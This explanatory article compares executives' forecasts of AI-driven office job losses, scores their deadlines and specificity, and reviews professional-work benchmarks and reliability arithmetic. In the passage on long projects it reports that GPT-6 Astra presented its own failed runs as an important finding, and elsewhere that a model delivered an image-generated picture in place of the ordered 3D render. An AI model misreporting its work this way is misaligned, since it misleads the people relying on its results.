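It is also unclear which message investors would rather hear. Axios' *CEOs shift messaging around AI and layoffs* (2026) points out that they want proof that spending on AI pays off. A lower wage bill is one kind of proof. In an interview quoted by CXM's *The AI Job Displacement Narrative Is Shifting. Employee Anxiety Isn’t*, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, suggested that people who confidently predict mass job losses may have "an ulterior motive", such as "raising money or whatever".

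The same suspicion applies to the optimists. Nvidia will probably sell more chips if voters and governments are relaxed about AI. Box has traditionally charged customers for each employee who uses its software, so Levie needs investors to believe that those employees will keep their jobs. Google, where Manyika and Hassabis work, wants to build data centers in a country where seven in ten people oppose having one nearby. Manyika complained to Newton that talk of wiping out half of all jobs was "scaring everybody". Shih was more critical of her own work than the others were of theirs, admitting that a product she launched did not help support staff as she had hoped. But she now runs a nonprofit for young people who can't find entry-level jobs, and it will attract more backing if the problem looks serious.

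## Dates, professions and specificity compared

The table lists each executive's main forecast in chronological order. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, and Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, appear here for the first time. Suleyman has two rows because he changed his forecast substantially between February and December 2026.

| Executive | Date spoken | Event | Share | Population or professions | Deadline | Measure | Confidence |
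|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg | January 10, 2025 | AI equals a mid-level engineer who writes code | Not given | Engineers at Meta and other AI companies | End of 2025 | None | "Probably" |
| Amodei | May 28, 2025 | AI eliminates jobs and unemployment rises | Half of the jobs; 10–20% unemployment | Entry-level white-collar jobs, including technology, finance, law and consulting | May 2026 to May 2030 | Unemployment rate, but none for entry-level jobs | "Could" |
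| Jassy | June 17, 2025 | AI reduces the workforce | Not given | Amazon's corporate staff | "In the next few years" | Corporate headcount | "Expect" |
| Farley | June 27, 2025 | AI replaces workers | "Literally half" | US white-collar workers | None | None | "Is gonna" |
| Musk | January 22, 2026 | AI becomes smarter than any human | Not given | None | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | None | "Might" for 2026, firmer for 2027 |
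| Suleyman | February 12, 2026 | AI fully automates tasks | "Most" | Computer work, such as that of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketers | February to August 2027 | None | "Will" |
| Altman | May 26, 2026 | Jobs disappear, later than he had expected | Not given | Entry-level white-collar jobs | None | None | "Still may" |
| Suleyman | December 7, 2026 | AI exceeds human-level performance | "Many, if not most" | Digital knowledge work tasks | 2027 or 2028 | None | "Likely" for 2027, "certainly" by 2028 |

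Musk's forecast is about how intelligent AI will become, while the others are about work. He made it at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, in a conversation with Larry Fink, the head of the investment company BlackRock. Rogelberg (2026) dates the conversation to January 22. According to the Forum's transcript, Musk said AI might be "smarter than any human" by the end of 2026, and would be "no later than next year". He expected it to be smarter than all of humanity combined by 2030 or 2031. He talked mostly about energy, rockets and robots, which he expects to outnumber people, and did not mention offices or any profession.

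Musk also told Fink that electricity was the main limit on AI's spread, and that by the end of the year companies might be making more chips than they could switch on. So even if he is right about how clever AI becomes, there might not be enough electricity for it to do most of the world's office work.

### Dates

Some of the executives made narrower forecasts as well. Two come from the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a public interview in March 2025. Amodei thought AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. He also expected AI to be able to do any remote work that people do on a computer within two to four years. In April 2025, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg 'predicts' AI will write most of Meta's code*, Zuckerberg gave AI 12 to 18 months to reach that point.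 With these included, the calendar looks like this:

- September 10, 2025: AI writes 90% of code (Amodei)
- December 31, 2025: AI equals a mid-level engineer (Zuckerberg)
- March 10, 2026: AI may write essentially all code (Amodei)
- October 29, 2026: AI writes most of Meta's code (Zuckerberg)
- December 31, 2026: AI might be smarter than any human (Musk)
- August 12, 2027: AI fully automates most office tasks (Suleyman, February version)
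- December 31, 2027: AI is smarter than any human (Musk); AI has likely passed human level on many digital tasks (Suleyman, December version)
- December 31, 2028: AI has certainly done so (Suleyman, December version)
- March 10, 2029: AI can do any remote work (Amodei)
- May 28, 2030: half of entry-level office jobs are gone and unemployment is 10–20% (Amodei)

The four deadlines up to October 2026 have passed, all for forecasts about programming. No forecast about law, accounting or unemployment has reached its deadline yet, so nobody can judge how well these executives predict office work in general.

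Jassy's forecast has not yet expired, but its time frame of "a few years" has no exact end date. If it means three to five years, the forecast expires between June 2028 and June 2030. Farley's and Altman's forecasts have no deadline.

Musk said only that AI "might" be that clever by the end of December, so his forecast will be hard to prove wrong then. The next forecast about office professions that can be proved wrong comes due on August 12, 2027.

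The executives' forecasts about AI's capabilities have much shorter timelines than their forecasts about job losses. Zuckerberg gave AI less than a year to become capable, Suleyman 18 months and Musk just under two years. Amodei's forecast about jobs runs for five years, and Farley's has no end date. The difference makes sense if employers take time to adopt a new tool, but it also means that the most alarming claims will take the longest to check.

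Anthropic gives an earlier date, expecting extremely powerful AI by early 2027. The AI safety group Redwood Research interprets Anthropic's description of this AI to mean that it could automate the vast majority of white-collar jobs, or tasks, that people can do remotely. Redwood adds that there might not be enough computing power to automate all of them at once.

### Professions

Law is the only profession that both Amodei and Suleyman mentioned. Amodei's "finance" overlaps with Suleyman's accountants but also includes bankers and analysts. Consulting is only in Amodei's forecast, while marketing and project management are only in Suleyman's. Zuckerberg's forecast is about engineers, and Jassy, Farley, Musk and Altman named no profession.

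Neither Amodei nor Suleyman seems to have explained why he chose law as an example. A likely reason is that lawyers and accountants are expensive and work mostly with documents and figures, which AI can read and produce. But they are awkward examples for a forecast of job losses, because only licensed people may legally do some of their work. This is less of a problem for Suleyman, who was talking about tasks. Amodei largely avoids it too, because he was talking about entry-level jobs, and trainees prepare work that someone more senior signs.

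Suleyman named no professions in his December forecast. If AI overtakes people at coding, translation and data analysis but not at drafting contracts or closing accounts, he could fairly say the December forecast had come true, but his February forecast would have failed for two of its four professions.

Most of them use software engineering as their precedent. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei called coding one of the areas where AI was advancing fastest, and said that AI would eventually do everything people can "in every industry". Suleyman cited coding as proof that the change had begun. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Call us whatever the hell you want’*, Altman told a panel in June 2025 that AI was like an intern who could work for a couple of hours, and that "at some point" it would be like an experienced software engineer who could work for a couple of days.

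Altman gave no date, but AI has since come close to his description. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR, a research group that tests how long a task AI can complete, found that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model could complete tasks of at least 16 hours, or two working days. METR requires the model to succeed only half the time at a given task length, a lower standard than most employers would apply to an experienced engineer.

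These executives run companies that employ many programmers, so coding is the office work they see most closely. It is also unusually easy to measure, because a shared repository records every change to a company's code and the company can count how many lines came from AI. Law firms have no comparable record of who wrote each clause of a contract.

Musk instead spoke about desk jobs in general, without singling out any profession. Fortune reports that he said on a podcast in January 2026 that white-collar jobs would go first and that, for anything "short of shaping atoms", AI could do "probably half or more of those jobs right now".

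### Specificity

One way to rank the forecasts is to give each a point for each of the six parts it states clearly and half a point for each it states loosely. For confidence, a full point requires a probability, while "will", "probably" and "expect" earn half a point and "could" earns nothing. The ranking below follows these scores, except that forecasts without a date go last.

1. Amodei, 4 points. He gave an event, a share and a population, but his range is four years wide, and the unemployment rate can settle only half of his forecast.
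2. Suleyman in February, 3.5 points. His date and professions are clear. His event and share are loose, and he gave no measure.
3. Jassy, 3.5 points. A fall in headcount is a clear event, but he did not say how large it would be, and outsiders know Amazon's corporate headcount only roughly.
4. Zuckerberg, 3 points. He gave a firm year, but companies don't agree on what a mid-level engineer is.
5. Suleyman in December, 2.5 points. He kept a clear date, but lost points for "many" and for dropping the professions.
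6. Musk, 1.5 points. Apart from the date, almost everything is missing.
7. Farley, 3 points but no date.
8. Altman, 2 points and no date.

Farley ranks below Musk, despite having twice as many points, because his prediction has no deadline. If AI has not replaced half of America's office workers by 2040, he can still say that it will. Musk's prediction could turn out wrong at the end of 2027, if no AI is smarter than every human by then, though he could still argue about what "smarter" means.

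Suleyman and Jassy are closer in the ranking. Suleyman places higher here because his forecast has an end date, but someone who cares more about being able to check a forecast than about its precision could put Jassy first, since Amazon's managers can count their staff and nobody has a count of office tasks.

Amodei's forecast would no longer rank first if the scoring penalized "could" more heavily, but that word comes from Axios' paraphrase. Two months earlier, at the Council on Foreign Relations, he had put his confidence that AI would soon do any remote work at "maybe 70 or 80 percent", and added that if progress stopped, people would spend the next ten years laughing at him. No forecast in the table includes a probability, and Amodei's would have scored 5 if he had also given one for job losses.

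### Which forecasts can be true together

Most of these forecasts could come true together, because they are about different events and different people. AI could become smarter than any human and automate most office tasks in 2027. Amazon's corporate staff could shrink by 2029, unemployment could reach 10% in early 2030, and half of America's office workers could lose their jobs later. This would also be consistent with Altman's view, because he said only that the losses were late.

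If Musk is right about 2027, Suleyman's December forecast is almost certainly right too, because an AI smarter than any human should beat people at many digital tasks. Suleyman could still be right if Musk is wrong, since an AI could outperform most accountants at reconciling accounts but be worse than a good scientist at choosing an experiment. Suleyman allowed a year longer than Musk for a much weaker claim, so he evidently expects slower progress.

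Amodei's forecast conflicts with that of Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who believes the number of jobs will stay the same. About 163 million Americans have jobs. If that number did not change and unemployment were 10%, the labor force would have to be about 181 million (163 ÷ 0.9), 11 million more than now. The labor force shrank by a million over the past year. Huang gave no date, so he could still be right after 2030, but he and Amodei can't both be right about the next few years.

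The executives disagree most sharply about what AI could already do. Musk said in January 2026 that it could do half or more of all desk jobs. Altman later said that AI mostly couldn't do much office work at the start of that year, and James Manyika's estimate of fewer than a tenth of occupations is also far from Musk's. If people who build AI disagree this much about what it could do in a particular month, reaching Suleyman's deadline won't be enough to settle whether he was right.

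### Whether the warnings stopped in late 2025

Angelo described Suleyman's February forecast as a return to an old theme. According to Angelo, chief executives made alarming predictions in "early 2025" and then went quiet until Musk resumed the warnings at Davos. The evidence for the quiet period is an article in *The Atlantic*, in which Josh Tyrangiel compared the executives' recent silence to seeing "a shark fin break the water".

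The table has a gap of nearly seven months between Farley in June 2025 and Musk in January 2026 mainly because everyone except Suleyman has only one row, although the gap appears to fit this account.

Amodei returned to his forecast about code in September and October, and repeated his forecast about entry-level jobs on *60 Minutes* in November. The same month, Fortune (2025) covered Musk's prediction that work would become optional.

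The large employers did become more cautious. In mid-2025, TechSpot wrote that leaders at Amazon, Shopify, JPMorgan Chase, Moderna and other companies were openly admitting what they used to discuss "in hushed tones". By October, Amazon was cutting 14,000 office jobs and Jassy was telling investors that AI was not the reason. Predicting a smaller workforce is easier than blaming AI while dismissing people, so Tyrangiel's remark may fairly describe employers even though it is wrong about AI developers.

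The account is also imprecise about when the silence began and ended. The two earlier warnings that Angelo mentions, Amodei's and Farley's, date from late May and late June 2025. Zuckerberg's and Amodei's forecasts from early 2025 were about programming. Musk's Davos talk is a poor example of a new warning about office work, since he never mentioned office work and ended by urging everyone to be "optimistic and excited about the future". His podcast remark about desk jobs that month and Amodei's January essay would have been better examples.

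### Zuckerberg's mid-level engineer

On Joe Rogan's podcast on January 10, 2025 (Fortune, 2025), Zuckerberg said that "probably in 2025" Meta and the other companies working on such AI would have one that could "effectively be a sort of mid-level engineer". He expected it to be very expensive to run at first (Fortune, 2025).

Zuckerberg sounded less sure on a call with investors later that month. Fortune (2025) reports that he said Meta would "focus on building" an agent with roughly the coding and problem-solving abilities of a good mid-level engineer, which is a goal, not a prediction. When he gave AI 12 to 18 months to write most of Meta's code, Engadget accused him of moving the goalposts. That is only partly fair, because the two forecasts are about different things. AI could write most of a company's code, one small piece at a time, without being able to do a mid-level engineer's job.

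Meta doesn't seem to have had an AI as good as a mid-level engineer by the end of 2025. Goldman (2026), in *Meta beats on Q4 revenue*, reports that Meta had fallen behind Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in leading models that year. According to Axios' *Zuck's vision for an AI-powered workforce* (2026), Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, said output per engineer had risen 30% since the start of 2025, mostly because of AI coding agents, and 80% over the year among the heaviest users. With a 30% rise, ten engineers do the work that used to take 13. If each engineer had worked with such an AI, their output should have come closer to doubling, unless the AI was too expensive to use much.

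In July 2026, Zuckerberg told Meta employees that AI agents had not "really accelerated in the way that we expected" over at least the previous four months, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg says Meta’s AI agent progress is slower than expected*. Aaj TV's *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected* reports that the company had already laid off about 10% of its staff in May and moved roughly 7,000 people to teams focused on AI.

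Within weeks, Zuckerberg told investors that AI was speeding up software development across Meta, but Channel Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg Says AI Is Accelerating Software Development at Meta* (2026) notes that the company gave no figures. Without them, it is hard to tell whether his other forecast, about most of Meta's code, came true by October.

The forecast also covered "the other companies", and the case is stronger there. Anthropic says its engineers start with tasks that someone else has specified and, as they gain experience, receive a goal and work out the method themselves. On the company's most open-ended programming tasks, Claude's rate of success without correction rose from about a quarter in late 2025 to 76% in May 2026. Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was still worse than their own in late 2025, but considered it about equal by mid-2026.

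Another Claude model judged these successes, so the percentages are approximate. But if a mid-level engineer is someone who can take a goal and work out how to achieve it, Zuckerberg's forecast came roughly true at Anthropic about half a year late. There is no good evidence that it had come true at Meta by then.

### Amodei's 90% of code

Amodei's forecast about code had a precise share and a short deadline, but people argued for a year about whether it had come true. On March 10, 2025, he said "we'll be there in three to six months", meaning a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code". He didn't say whose code. He had just said "what we are finding", which suggests Anthropic's own, but "the world" suggests everyone's.

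In October 2025, after the six months had passed, Marc Benioff of Salesforce asked Amodei about his prediction. Amodei replied that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei said it was true on many teams, but "not uniformly".

Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that the 90% claim was not true. Redwood estimated that AI had written about half of the merged code, meaning code that engineers had added to Anthropic's shared codebase. A minority of teams had reached 90%. With single-use scripts included, the overall share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%.

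Redwood also worked out how wrong Amodei had been. A range of three to six months suggests that he thought four and a half months the likeliest, and that he would have given about a 65% chance to six months or less. That leaves 35% for what actually happened. Forecasters can score such a miss in bits:

credit to the critic = log₂(critic's probability of what happened ÷ Amodei's probability of it)

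A critic who had given "not within six months" an 80% chance would receive a credit of log₂(0.80 ÷ 0.35), or about 1.2 bits. Redwood's own estimate was a little over one bit. That is a modest loss, about the same as from giving a 50% chance to an event that a rival was sure of.

In January 2026, Boris Cherny said AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code and that he had not written any himself for more than two months, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic's own figure for May was lower, at over 80% of merged code, compared with a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic says its leaders' estimates of 90% or more include scripts and experiments.

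Even the 80% figure may understate Claude's share relative to human programmers, because other software generates some of the remaining code. If Claude wrote 82% of the merged lines and other programs generated 9%, people would have written only 9%. Claude's share of the lines written by either it or a person would then be 82 ÷ 91, or 90%.

So the forecast was probably about right for all of Anthropic's code by early 2026, a few months late. For merged code it was close but unconfirmed in May, eight months late. For the world's code it was far off:

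- DX's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* asked developers at more than 500 organizations in early 2026 how much of their merged code they believed AI had written, and the average was about 30%.
- Amplifying (2026) looked at the 600 most recent public proposals for code changes on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, in August 2026. It found visible signs of an AI agent in 21% of them. A sample that small could be off by about three percentage points either way, and many developers use AI without leaving a visible sign.

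Amodei's prediction for March 2026 is harder to fault, because he said only that AI "may" be writing essentially all code by then. Daring Fireball had saved the prediction for a year, expecting to laugh at it, but *Claim Chowder* (2026) concludes that Amodei's main mistake was oversimplifying.

Amodei complained in September 2025 that people thought his prediction had failed "because we didn't fire 90% of the engineers". They had confused the share of code AI would write with the share of engineers who would lose their jobs. He was right to object, because he had said in the original interview that programmers would still have to decide what an app should do, how to design it and whether the design was secure.

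The share of code AI writes doesn't show how much faster the work goes either. Redwood guessed that even with AI writing 90% of the code, Anthropic's engineers would be less than twice as productive, since AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. But in March 2026, the typical researcher Anthropic polled estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

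Suleyman's February forecast includes no measure, so it is open to the same disputes. In August 2027 Microsoft could point to its best teams or its own tests, critics could point to an average law firm, and both sets of figures might be correct. The code forecast also gives a very rough idea of how late he might be. Redwood expected reaching 90% to take 9 to 15 months instead of six, or 1.5 to 2.5 times as long. If Suleyman's 18 months stretched by the same factor, AI would automate most office tasks between May 2028 and November 2029. But that is a guess from a single case, in the profession where AI had made the most progress.

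## Whether AI can do the work of the professions named

By December 2026, eight months before Suleyman's original deadline, researchers had built several tests from real professional work. On the most recent tests, the best models completed from about a sixth to about 70% of the work to the required standard. The scores vary this much mainly because some tests use separate, well-defined tasks, while others use whole projects or working days.

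### Separate tasks and whole projects

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on separate tasks drawn from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, in 44 occupations across the nine largest sectors of the US economy. The occupations include lawyers, accountants and project managers, but not marketers. Other professionals compare the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. At the launch in autumn 2025, they judged the best model's work at least as good as the expert's in just under half of the comparisons. By December 2025, OpenAI reported that the equivalent figure for its model GPT-5.2 was about 71%.

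GDPval does not measure full automation. If it did, its results would mean that AI could already do most professional tasks two months before Suleyman made his forecast. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), which reviews GDPval and two similar tests, explains the test's limits. The tasks are well-defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that AI could automate a profession from end to end. An average score also hides how bad the failures are.

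The Remote Labor Index, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI on whole freelance projects instead. The sample has 240 projects in 23 fields, which in total took professionals over 6,000 hours and were worth more than $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The typical project took a person 11.5 hours, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese technology report. Human graders compare the AI's work with what the paid freelancer delivered, and the "automation rate" is the share of projects on which the AI did at least as well.

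*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) reported a top score of 2.5% when the test came out. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or about 38 of the 240 projects, by July 2026. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1%, a figure from an incomplete run of 218 projects. Anthropic has released stronger models since, so 15.8% is probably out of date.

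GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis launched on November 1, 2026, is more recent and includes law and finance. Its 206 tasks cover 11 fields, which its makers chose because they expect the most advanced models to matter most there. The best model scored 12% at launch. By November 26, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led with 19.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 followed with 16.4%, according to *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026). These overall scores also cover chip design, biology and cybersecurity, and both models lost some points because their safety filters blocked certain tasks.

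The research group Epoch AI tried to automate its own office work. Six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data center research and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account and about as much background information as a new employee would get. Each had one attempt and no human help.

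*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. This doesn't mean they could do 65% of the work, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every task if an employee had submitted it, and the models may have earned most of their points on the easier criteria. In November, Hong repeated the exercise with the newest models, and again none met the standard Epoch expects of its staff (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

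Epoch's test is small, and its staff graded work they know especially well, so another office might accept lower-quality work. But the test comes closest to what "fully automated" would mean in practice. Hong and her colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

### Why whole projects are harder

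GPT-5.2 matched or beat experts on about 71% of GDPval's comparisons but completed only 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Part of this gap exists because the freelance projects in the Index include a lot of 3D modeling, architecture, video and audio, which require specialized software, while lawyers and accountants mostly work with text and figures. The low score therefore probably understates what AI can do in a law firm, although the other causes of the gap would apply there too.

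AI models can lack context that employees have. A test task comes with the files it needs, but an employee also knows things like which client always pays late and which partner hates long memos. Epoch tried to supply this kind of knowledge by giving the models many examples of its graphic style, but Fable 5.1 still produced a chart cluttered with too much information. An Epoch designer given the same assignment made a clean, simple one.

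In a long project, an early mistake can also spoil the work that follows. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment for Epoch and set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. The model might have analyzed the results well in a shorter test that began with finished data, but here somebody had to notice that the data was bad.

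A more practical problem is that, to finish a job, an AI has to operate the email, accounting packages and customer databases in which office workers spend much of their day. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, at roughly 40 minutes per task. The company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and needed about 75 minutes. This is quick progress, but a firm would be unlikely to trust an assistant with its client accounts if it fails more than a quarter of the time.

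### Reliability, checking and retrying

A little arithmetic shows why a model that rarely makes mistakes can still fail most long tasks. If a task has *n* steps, and the AI gets each one right with probability *p* independently of the others, then:

chance that the whole task is right = *pⁿ*

A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a 20-step task without error about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). At 99% per step, it will do so about 82% of the time. So a model that goes from one error in 20 steps to one in 100 can look as if it has suddenly learned to do the job.

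Checking changes the result a great deal. Suppose that after each step a checker catches a share *c* of the errors, and the AI then tries that step once more with the same reliability:

chance that a step ends up right = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *c* × *p*

| Reliability per step | No checking | Checker catches half of errors | Checker catches 80% | Checker catches all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 59% | 79% | 95% |
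| 99% | 82% | 90% | 96% | Over 99% |

The table's figures are optimistic because they assume that the checker never rejects good work and that a second attempt is independent of the first. An AI that has misread the client's instructions will probably misread them again, and a checker built on a similar model may misread them the same way.

The Center for AI Safety improved AI workers' results on the Remote Labor Index by adding an AI critic. The critic reviews each project as a demanding client would, and the AI worker revises the project until the critic approves it or the money runs out. But when the Center tried using AI as the final judge, the AI judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human graders passed 6.25%.

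The AI judge passed about 43 of the 240 projects, while the humans passed 15. Even if the judge recognized all 15 good projects, 28 of the 43 it passed were not good enough. In that case, it caught 197 of the 225 bad projects, or 88%, but most of the work it approved was still bad because so few projects were good. One of GPT-5.5's projects included an attractive picture of a bathroom that was made with an image generator instead of from the 3D model the client had ordered. To notice this, the judge would have had to open the model in the right program.

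Retrying also costs money. The Center allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project. If every attempt used the full amount, each acceptable project would cost about $950 (150 ÷ 0.158), more than the roughly $600 the average project was worth. But many attempts cost less than the limit, and prices may fall.

In the projects the Center studied, the kind of work matters more than the number of steps. The Center found that AI did not fail more often on projects that take people longer. Current models can't do some work that a skilled person finishes quickly, such as transcribing music, but they can finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours.

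Having a person check the work is the obvious remedy for AI's errors, and most firms that use AI probably do this. But a task is fully automated only if no person has to check the result, though the AI may check its own work.

### Software, the test case

AI should come closest to full automation in programming, which Suleyman cites as his precedent. FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark that the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades AI's changes to a program on whether the program's maintainers would accept them. Anthropic reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in its comparison. In June, Fable 5 had scored 29.3% on the hardest part of the benchmark's previous version, according to Vellum's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 Benchmarks Explained*. The two versions differ, so the gain is only a rough sign of progress.

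Companies' private code may be harder for AI. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a test of ten tasks from real companies' private code, such as calculating taxes, billing correctly and migrating customers. Fable 5.1 had the highest score, 38.8%. The models could not have seen this code in training, and they had to work out each company's own rules and habits. Ten tasks is a very small sample, but the result may be relevant to law and accounting firms, which also have private files and house rules.

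In a 2025 experiment by the research group METR, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on software they knew well, and METR decided at random when they could use AI. They took 19% longer with it, though they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. People once cited the study as evidence that AI did not help skilled programmers at all.

That result applies to the tools of early 2025. METR began a larger experiment in August 2025 and published the first results in February 2026. Developers returning from the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new participants took 4% less. Both estimates were uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect, but METR thought they probably understated the time saved. Many developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the experiment missed some of the work where AI helped most.

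The later results reverse the old finding, but they do not show full automation, because a person was doing the work in every case. The first study is still a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much time AI saves them, including the fourfold gain that Anthropic's researchers reported for themselves in March 2026.

### The four professions in turn

Few of these tests have separate results for each profession, so the table is partly a judgment based on the kinds of work that models did well or badly across all the tests.

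| Profession | AI can often finish alone | A person still has to check | No good test exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Filling in standard forms, updating case records | Contracts, legal research, court filings | Advising a worried client, negotiating, choosing a strategy |
| Accounting | Posting and categorizing routine transactions | Reconciliations, accruals, variance analysis | Deciding whether a client's explanation is believable |
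| Project management | Updating calendars and task lists | Schedules, budgets, progress reports | Settling a dispute between colleagues, getting a late supplier to hurry |
| Marketing | Updating customer records, making basic charts | Advertisements, videos, campaign reports | Choosing an audience and a message, protecting a brand |

**Law.** GDPx offers the most recent evidence, and it gives little support to the idea that AI will soon replace lawyers. On its legal tasks, a model normally earns credit only if the whole answer is right. Kan and colleagues describe the legal and finance tasks as "extremely difficult", and they gave partial credit in one comparison to get more information from them. This suggests that even the best models rarely completed one perfectly.

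Such strict grading suits a court filing, where one invented precedent can ruin the document, but it is too strict for a first draft, which a lawyer can correct in much less time than it would take to write. GDPx also concentrates on work that is hard enough to justify an expensive model, so we can learn little from it about the routine letters and forms that take up much of many lawyers' time, and AI could be doing much better on those. On the present evidence, AI can help with most of a lawyer's documents but can't be trusted to finish most of them.

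Accounting is probably the most promising of the four for full automation, because its records contain automatic checks. Every transaction appears twice, as a debit and as a credit, and the totals have to agree. Bank statements provide another check. When the figures don't match, an AI can look for the mistake and try again without asking anyone, which moves accounting toward the right-hand side of the reliability table.

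But books can balance and still be wrong. If the AI records a new delivery van as a repair, the totals still agree, but the reported profit is too low. The accounting test by Benchek and colleagues covers this kind of bookkeeping, but not the 12 hours a week the hypothetical accountant spends on other work.

**Project management.** A project manager does few long tasks and many short ones, which change as other people miss deadlines or change their minds. The closest test is ORGWorld, which simulates nine-hour workdays in which models must follow company rules while their responsibilities change. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%. Thirteen of the 18 models tested completed less than 20% of the days.

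A score of almost 70% is impressive and means success on most days, but a manager who failed on three days out of ten would soon lose the job. If each day is independent, Fable 5.2 would complete a five-day week without failing only about 16% of the time (0.696⁵). Simulated colleagues are also easier to deal with than real ones, who forget to reply, take offense or agree to a date they know they will miss. AI can already do much of the record-keeping that OpenAI advertises, such as organizing calendars, but no test shows that it can get a real team to finish on time.

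**Marketing.** Of the professions named, marketing has the best evidence on finished products and the worst evidence on results. One project in the Remote Labor Index asked for a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company and supplied only a voiceover file. Newer models produced smoother animation that matched the sound better, but the Center for AI Safety writes that a client would not accept even Fable 5's version as finished work. Epoch's cluttered chart also suggests that AI output can fall short of finished work. An imperfect advertisement may still be good enough for a small business that would otherwise have none.

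None of these tests measures whether an advertisement sells anything. Agents' Last Exam, a test that the computer scientist Dawn Song announced in 2026, covers 55 desk-based occupations with help from more than 300 experts. *AI #172*, an issue of a newsletter on AI, quotes Song's promise of "objective grading" with no human judges. This makes the test easy to repeat, but it is hard to see how it could grade a slogan. A company could run its own test by showing an AI's campaign and an agency's campaign to similar groups of customers and comparing sales. That would be more convincing than any grader's opinion, though it would take months and provide little information about damage to the brand.

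### What would count by August 2027

Whether AI could complete most of the projects in the Remote Labor Index by August 2027 depends on how one extends the current trend. The top score rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in about eight months, or 1.7 percentage points a month. If it kept rising by that many points each month, it would reach about 37% by then, which is less than half of the projects.

But scores on tests like this often rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach 100%. A common way to model this is to assume that the odds of success grow at a constant rate. The odds rose sevenfold in eight months, from 1:39 to about 1:5.3. At the same rate, the score would reach about 58% by March 2027 and pass 80% by August. Neither estimate deserves much confidence, because there are only two data points and some of the rise came from the larger budget and the AI critic. But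 they do show that a score of 16% in July 2026 did not rule out the forecast.

A high score on freelance projects would still not settle a forecast about lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketers. A fair test of what AI can do in those professions would need to meet these conditions:

- **Tasks:** a representative sample of the computer work in each of the four professions, including the dull parts, weighted by the hours people spend on it.
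- **Conditions:** the files, software and background that a new employee would have. The AI may check its own work and try again, but no person may help.
- **Standard:** experienced professionals, who don't know whether a person or an AI did the work, accept the AI's version without changes at least as often as a competent colleague's. Serious errors are no more common.
- **Result:** AI meets that standard on tasks that fill more than half of the hours in each profession.

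If "most" applies to office work as a whole, the forecast requires only that AI can do more than half the work on average across the four professions, so a high share in accounting could offset a low share in law. If the forecast is about adoption, a survey would also have to show that offices had handed the work over to AI.

To reach the threshold, AI would have to do more than 20 of the invented accountant's 40 hours of work. Data entry and reconciliation together take only 18, so it would have to do both without her help and also take over her variance analysis or her schedules and accruals.

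## Whether automating tasks reduces the number of jobs

If AI takes over 36 of the invented accountant's 40 weekly hours, her firm could give her ten times as many clients, so that the work AI can't do fills her week again. Or it could keep the same clients and employ one accountant where it used to employ ten. Amodei described the first outcome when he spoke to banks in May 2026, but his forecast a year earlier was closer to the second. The outcome depends on how far the remaining work can expand and how much more of it customers will buy.

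### The work that is left

If AI does a share *s* of a job and takes no time over it, there is a simple ceiling on what the worker can produce:

greatest possible rise in output per worker = 1 ÷ (1 − *s*)

If AI does 90% of the accountant's work, her output can rise to at most ten times what it was. But she also has to check what the AI has done. If she needs 4 hours to check what used to take her 36 hours to do, her old 40 hours of work now takes 8, and her output rises only fivefold.

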